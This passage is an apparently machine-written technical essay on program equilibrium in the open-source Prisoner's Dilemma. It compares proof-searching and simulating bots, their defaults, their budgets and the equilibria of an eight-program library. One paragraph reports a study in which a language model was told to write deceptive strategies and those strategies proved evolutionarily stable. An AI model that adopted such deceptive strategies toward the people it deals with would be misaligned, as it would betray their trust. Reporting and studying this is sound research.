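Cooper and colleagues propose simulating the opponent. A two-search program could do this after both searches fail, cooperating with a small probability ε, as FairBot does, and otherwise copying the simulated action. It could then easily predict a network that runs quickly, even if the network's weights are hard to interpret. Two copies of the program with large search budgets would still cooperate through the cooperation search, without starting the simulation. The simulation would need a time limit, and the program would use its default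 action against opponents that exceeded it.

A program could also estimate how likely an unfamiliar opponent is to cooperate. Levine suggests that programs may need graded confidence of this kind and points to logical induction, a method that assigns prices to unproved mathematical statements as if they were shares. Its defining condition is that no trader who computes in polynomial time and takes bounded risks can make unlimited profits from these prices. The default could then cooperate if "this opponent cooperates" had a high enough price, and so avoid defecting against many cooperators it cannot read. However, the condition concerns profits over an unlimited series of trading days, so the price can be wrong on any particular day. A defector with a misleadingly high price would still get 3, so for every possible defector the chance that the default cooperates would have to stay at or below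 2/3.

### Whether a larger budget would do instead

A programmer who dislikes every choice of default might instead raise k, so that the default applies to fewer opponents. For each opponent that halts and does not act at random, some budget is large enough to prove what it will do.

The owner's gain from a larger budget depends on the program's default and on which opponents become predictable. If the program defects by default, the owner gains 2 for each matching opponent whose cooperation the program can now verify, but loses 1 for each unconditional cooperator, because the program no longer defects against it. If the program cooperates by default, the owner gains 1 for each defector the program can now identify. Opponents gain more from a defecting program's larger budget than its owner does, since an unconditional cooperator's payoff rises from −1 to 2.

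It is still unclear how large k needs to be. Levine lists as an open problem how much longer the proof given by Löb's theorem can be than the proof of its premise. Programmers could use a polynomial bound with explicit constants to choose a budget large enough for two copies to cooperate. As a first step, Levine proposes running bounded searches in a weak proof system for two specific programs and recording the smallest k at which they cooperate. Using Payor's lemma would help somewhat, since according to *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* this approach is roughly three times as efficient in proof length and complexity, but it applies to programs with a different condition for cooperating.

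Raising every program's budget together may not help with opponents whose actions depend on a failed search. Duclaux and colleagues, whose programs all use the same proof system, think the only remedy is a larger budget than the opponent's.

A larger budget also helps more in recognizing cooperators than in recognizing defectors. An author who wants to cooperate will try to keep the proof of cooperation short, and may succeed once k is large enough. An author who wants to exploit a cooperative default can read k in the code before choosing a program, and some defectors stay undecided at every k. Raising the budget therefore makes a defecting default less harmful, because fewer cooperators remain undecided, but r is still limited to 2/3, so it remains unsafe to cooperate by default with certainty.

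## Which defaults reach mutual cooperation in a mixed population

People who write their programs independently will not all choose the same method, so a default has to work against programs that simulate their opponents as well as programs that search for proofs. It also has to do well enough that other people would still submit the program after seeing its results.

### Simulators paired with proof searchers

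*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* pairs the ε-grounded FairBot with three programs that search for proofs and defect by default: DUPOC, CIMCIC and a version of PrudentBot. Any two of the four cooperate with each other, and each pair is a program equilibrium. This requires 0 < ε ≤ 2/3 and a further condition on PrudentBot. CliqueBot is incompatible with all four because it defects against any program whose text differs from its own.

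The proof that DUPOC and FairBot cooperate uses Löb's theorem in the same way as the proof for DUPOC and a program that runs DUPOC and copies its action. FairBot's random step doesn't invalidate the proof, because it can only make FairBot cooperate, so FairBot is certain to cooperate if DUPOC does.

The proof for CIMCIC doesn't need Löb's theorem. CIMCIC looks for a proof that its own cooperation implies its opponent's, and when the opponent is FairBot, that implication follows directly from FairBot's code.

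Peano Arithmetic has no built-in notion of chance, so the note gives FairBot a string of random bits as an extra input. If ε is 1/16, for example, FairBot cooperates immediately when the first four bits are all 0. The proofs then have only two cases: strings that begin with four zeros and strings that don't.

The original PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent defects against a constant defector. FairBot cooperates with a constant defector with probability ε, so the original PrudentBot would defect against FairBot for any ε above 0. The note's version only requires a proof that the opponent defects against a constant defector with probability at least θ, so it and FairBot cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε. With ε = 0.05, they cooperate if θ is 0.9, but PrudentBot defects if θ is 0.99.

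In the note, proof searches run without limit, and FairBot waits for them to finish. Suppose FairBot instead stops simulating DUPOC after a million steps, long before DUPOC's search ends. If FairBot then defects, it is no longer certain to cooperate, so DUPOC finds no proof and defects as well. If FairBot then cooperates, DUPOC can prove this by writing out the million steps, if its budget is large enough, and both programs cooperate. In this match, FairBot needs a cooperative default to reach mutual cooperation, although the same default would give a slow defector a payoff of 3.

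The note doesn't cover CUPOD, but its match with an unlimited FairBot can be worked out. FairBot sometimes cooperates at random, so a sound system can't prove that FairBot is certain to defect. CUPOD therefore cooperates by default, and FairBot copies it. Without the random step (ε = 0), a proof that FairBot defects would make CUPOD defect, which would make FairBot defect, so by Löb's theorem both would defect when k is large. The same would happen with ε = 0.05 if CUPOD accepted a proof that its opponent defects at least 90% of the time.

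CUPOD and FairBot get 2 each, but they are not in equilibrium. FairBot's owner could switch to DUPOC and get 3.

### A library of eight programs

Duclaux and colleagues worked out every match among eight programs. Two of them always play the same action, and four simulate their opponents:

- TitForTatBot copies the action its opponent plays against a constant cooperator.
- DBot does the opposite of what its opponent plays against a constant defector.
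- OBot cooperates only if its opponent cooperates with both constant programs.
- EBot defects if its opponent cooperates with a constant defector. Otherwise, it cooperates if its opponent cooperates with a constant cooperator or with a program that simulates and copies that opponent.

OBot, like DBot and EBot, comes from the 2013 tournament. The last two programs are DUPOC and CUPOD, which have the same large budget. Each entry in the table lists the row program's action first. The row program gets 3 for DC, 2 for CC, 0 for DD and −1 for CD. The last column is its total payoff against one of each program.

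| | Always C | Always D | TitForTatBot | DBot | OBot | EBot | DUPOC | CUPOD | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always C | CC | CD | CC | CD | CC | CD | CC | CC | 7 |
| Always D | DC | DD | DD | DC | DD | DD | DD | DD | 6 |
| TitForTatBot | CC | DD | CC | DC | CD | DC | CC | CC | 13 |
| DBot | DC | CD | CD | DD | CD | CD | CD* | CC | 0 |
| OBot | CC | DD | DC | DC | DD | DC | DD | DD | 11 |
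| EBot | DC | DD | CD | DC | CD | CC | CD* | CC | 7 |
| DUPOC | CC | DD | CC | DC* | DD | DC* | CC | DC | 15 |
| CUPOD | CC | DD | CC | CC | DD | CC | CD | DD | 7 |

An asterisk marks a result that depends on the unproved convention that a proof of a failed search doesn't fit within the budget. Only DUPOC's matches with DBot and EBot depend on it. Duclaux and colleagues proved the outcome of each match both if the proof fits and if it doesn't.

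The proof checker Lean has verified the other results as theorems. Some, such as DUPOC's defection against a constant defector, follow from soundness and hold at every budget. Others hold only when the budget k is large enough. For example, Duclaux and colleagues showed that DUPOC cooperates with a constant cooperator by using Gödel's completeness theorem, under which any statement true in every structure that satisfies the axioms has a proof. That proof fits within the budget once k is large enough, but the completeness theorem doesn't give the proof's length.

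The formalization has about 159,000 lines, most of them written by language models. A reader who trusts Lean and the underlying logic library needs to check only ten definitions and the theorem statements. About 96,000 of the lines prove that the proof system can verify its own proofs with limited resources, a fact required for the bounded version of Löb's theorem.

### Why DUPOC scores 15 and CUPOD 7

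CUPOD reaches mutual cooperation with four of the eight programs and DUPOC with only three, yet DUPOC's total is more than twice as high. Each gets 2 from the constant cooperator and from TitForTatBot, and 0 from the constant defector and from OBot. The whole difference of 8 points comes from the other four matches:

| Opponent | DUPOC's payoff | CUPOD's payoff | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBot | 3* | 2 | 1 |
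| EBot | 3* | 2 | 1 |
| DUPOC | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| CUPOD | 3 | 0 | 3 |

DBot and EBot cooperate with both CUPOD and DUPOC. CUPOD finds no proof that they defect, so it cooperates by default. Under the convention, DUPOC finds no proof that they cooperate, so it defects and gets 3 from each. Under the opposite convention, DUPOC would cooperate with both and get 2 from each. It would then reach mutual cooperation with five partners and score 13 in total.

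The other 6 points come from self-play and the match between the two programs, and don't depend on the convention. That match counts twice because it raises DUPOC's total and lowers CUPOD's.

DUPOC gets 9 of its 15 points by defecting against programs that cooperate with it. Its advantage over CUPOD disappears if the opponents' payoffs count too. DUPOC's eight matches produce 18 points in total, the same as CUPOD's, but DUPOC's opponents get 3 of those points and CUPOD's get 11. Under the opposite convention, DUPOC's matches would produce 22 points.

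The 8-point gap between DUPOC and CUPOD reflects both their defaults and what they search for. Changing only the last line of each program isolates the effect of the default. With a cooperative default, DUPOC always cooperates, and its total falls from 15 to 7. With a defecting default, CUPOD always defects, and its total falls from 7 to 6. In this library, then, it is better to defect by default after searching for a proof of cooperation, but slightly better to cooperate by default after searching for a proof of defection.

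The program that searches for both proofs, starting with cooperation, is not in the library. If it cooperates by default and its budget is large, it reaches mutual cooperation with at least five of the eight programs: the constant cooperator, TitForTatBot, DBot, EBot and DUPOC. It scores 0 against the constant defector. Neither it nor CUPOD ever defects against a cooperator, so they either both cooperate or both defect when they play each other. OBot defects against it, so it scores 0 if it can prove the defection and −1 if it can't. That proof again requires showing that a search fails. Its total is therefore between 9 and 12, which is higher than CUPOD's but lower than DUPOC's, even though it reaches mutual cooperation with more programs than DUPOC does.

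### Which mixtures are in equilibrium

A total against one of each program says little about what people would submit if they could respond to each other. Duclaux and colleagues therefore let each player choose a program at random, with any probabilities, and computed all the Nash equilibria of this larger game. There are infinitely many, but one can construct them all by mixing 21 "extreme" equilibria, which are the corner points of the set. They form three connected groups, or components:

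| Probability of mutual cooperation | Mixtures that either player can use | Payoff to each player | Extreme equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DUPOC alone; 2/3 always C and 1/3 DUPOC; 2/3 TitForTatBot and 1/3 DUPOC; 2/3 always C, 2/9 TitForTatBot and 1/9 DUPOC | 2 | 16 |
| 11/18 | 1/2 always C, 1/3 OBot and 1/6 EBot | 1.5 | 1 |
| 0 | Always D alone; 2/3 always D and 1/3 OBot | 0 | 4 |

The two players can use different mixtures from the same row, which is why four mixtures give 16 equilibria in the first row.

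In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players submit DUPOC with probability at least 1/9, because otherwise an opponent could gain by exploiting the remaining programs. A constant defector gets 3 from a constant cooperator and 0 from DUPOC or TitForTatBot, so a player gains by switching to it if the share of constant cooperators is above 2/3. OBot gets 3 from TitForTatBot, 2 from a constant cooperator and 0 from DUPOC. If the share of constant cooperators is 2/3, a player gains by switching to OBot when TitForTatBot's share is above 2/9, so DUPOC's share must be at least 1/9.

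No equilibrium includes CUPOD, and removing it from the library leaves the same three components and 21 extreme equilibria. In the fully cooperative equilibria, CUPOD gets −1 whenever it meets DUPOC, so it averages at most 1.67 while the other programs get 2.

Removing DUPOC wouldn't help CUPOD, even though DUPOC is the only program in the library that exploits CUPOD. Full cooperation would still require a program that stops players from switching to OBot, and CUPOD would be the only one left that could do this while cooperating with the rest. Both players would therefore have to submit CUPOD some of the time. But two copies of CUPOD defect against each other, so cooperation would not be complete.

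The two-search program with a cooperative default would do better than CUPOD. It gets a payoff of 2 against the constant cooperator, TitForTatBot and DUPOC, the same as they get against each other, so it could survive alongside them in small numbers. CUPOD's absence from the equilibria therefore does not rule out a cooperative default.

Under the opposite convention, the fully cooperative component still exists but is smaller. A mixture of 2/3 constant cooperators and 1/3 DUPOC is no longer in equilibrium, because DBot and EBot would score 3 against the constant cooperators and 2 against DUPOC. Adding enough TitForTatBot restores equilibrium, because DBot and EBot score −1 against it. DUPOC's minimum share is still 1/9. Two more isolated equilibria appear, with mutual cooperation in 14/27 and 43/147 of matches.

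### Which equilibrium a population reaches

Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, so Duclaux and colleagues also studied which equilibrium a population would reach. They used replicator dynamics, a model in which each program's share grows if its average payoff is above the population's average and shrinks if it is below. When all eight programs have equal shares, the population's average payoff is 1.03. DUPOC gets 1.88, so its share grows, while CUPOD gets 0.88, so its share shrinks.

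All 1,000 randomly drawn starting populations reached full cooperation. DUPOC survived in every run, with a final share between 15% and 100%. It coexisted with both constant cooperators and TitForTatBot in 955 runs and was the only remaining strategy in just 8.

Once only these three programs remain, they all get a payoff of 2 and their shares stop changing. The model has no chance events, but in a real population the share of constant cooperators might drift above 2/3 by luck, and defectors could then spread.

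Duclaux and colleagues repeated the analysis with other libraries and with the opposite convention:

| Library | Runs that reached full cooperation |
|---|---|
| Seven programs (without CUPOD) | 100% |
| Eight programs | 100% |
| Ten programs (adding CupodTrollBot and DupocTrollBot) | 97.5% |
| Twelve programs (also adding CIMCIC and DIMDID) | 100% |
| Eight programs, opposite convention | 95.9% |

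DupocTrollBot cooperates with every program except DUPOC, so a constant defector earns 3 against it and DUPOC earns 0. This can make DUPOC very rare before it can spread. Adding CIMCIC solves this problem, because CIMCIC treats the original eight programs exactly as DUPOC does, but DupocTrollBot doesn't recognize it. CIMCIC survived alongside DUPOC in every run.

Most runs that failed to reach full cooperation were still at mutual defection when the simulation stopped, but might have recovered later. In a population of constant defectors and OBots, DUPOC gets a positive payoff only when it meets a copy of itself. If its share of the population is x, its average payoff is 2x, while the others get almost nothing. Starting from a very small x, it needs about 1/(2x) units of time to become common. For a starting share of one in ten billion, that is 5 billion units, but Duclaux and colleagues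 stopped the simulation after 1 billion.

Other populations have not favoured cooperation as consistently. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, the language model Kimi-K2 was instructed to write programs that maximize its payoff, that do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, or that do so using deception where useful. Each program played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the model could revise it after seeing the opponent's previous code. In replicator dynamics based on the average payoffs, both the cooperative type and the deceptive type were stable. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid, the programs written only to maximize payoff took over. Repeated rounds change the incentives, so these results don't contradict those for single matches, but they show how much the outcome can depend on the game and on the programs people submit.

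### Limits that could favour a generous default

The results for the eight programs are about as certain as results of this kind can be, apart from the starred cells. They prove that a program that defects by default can sustain full cooperation in a varied population. They don't establish how often this would happen with other programs, because Duclaux and colleagues chose the library by hand and every equilibrium depends on the programs in that library.

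The paper justifies its small library by noting that adding strictly dominated programs doesn't change the equilibria, but many programs someone might submit are not strictly dominated. For example, the library has no programs that search an opponent's code for particular text, although Filan recalls that many people submitted such programs to the Manifold tournament.

Equal budgets put CUPOD at a disadvantage. If CUPOD's budget were only 10 characters and DUPOC's were very large, DUPOC could easily prove that CUPOD's search fails, and both would cooperate. But CUPOD would then also cooperate with programs that always defect. An intermediate budget might let CUPOD identify simple defectors while still letting DUPOC prove that CUPOD's search fails, but nobody has worked out what happens in that case.

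The model also doesn't reduce a program's payoff for searching. If searching lowered DUPOC's payoff by 0.1, DUPOC would get 1.9 in a fully cooperative population, while a constant cooperator would still get 2. Constant cooperators would spread until defectors could exploit them. This would favour generous programs that don't search, at least for a while, but not CUPOD, which also searches. Critch and colleagues suggest including this reduction when studying populations that contain PrudentBot. They expect that PrudentBot could drive out constant cooperators by exploiting them, which would leave defectors with fewer programs to exploit.

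For the choice of default, this library's most important omission is probably simulators that can fail to reach a conclusion. Only DUPOC and CUPOD can run out of budget. The four simulators have no time limits, so they wait for every proof search to finish. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* points out that real simulators have limited resources and would sometimes reach no conclusion. They would therefore need defaults of their own.

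The library also has no opponents that reward a cooperative default. Every cooperator that DUPOC defects against cooperates anyway, so DUPOC gains from each of these false defections. Suppose the library included programs that simulate their opponent and copy its action, but have code too long for DUPOC or CUPOD to prove anything about. CUPOD would cooperate with each and get 2, while DUPOC would defect and get 0. Four such programs would make the totals equal, at 15 each. But each additional defector that neither program could identify would lower CUPOD's total by 1 and leave DUPOC's unchanged.

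Real programs may also predict their opponents wrongly, which never happens in the library because its proof system is sound. In 2025, *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* tested whether language models could read 239 strategies and predict which would cooperate with a constant cooperator for ten rounds. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time. A program that relied on such predictions would sometimes cooperate with defectors and defect against cooperators without reaching its default action.

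Critch and colleagues asked a more general question about the conditions under which a population containing DUPOC evolves into one where every program rewards legible cooperation. That question remains open. The simulated populations reached full cooperation, but most still contained programs that do not reward legible cooperation. TitForTatBot, which survived in 985 of the 1,000 runs with the eight programs, bases its action only on how its opponent treats a constant cooperator. It defects against EBot, even though a few short simulations are enough to verify that EBot cooperates with it.
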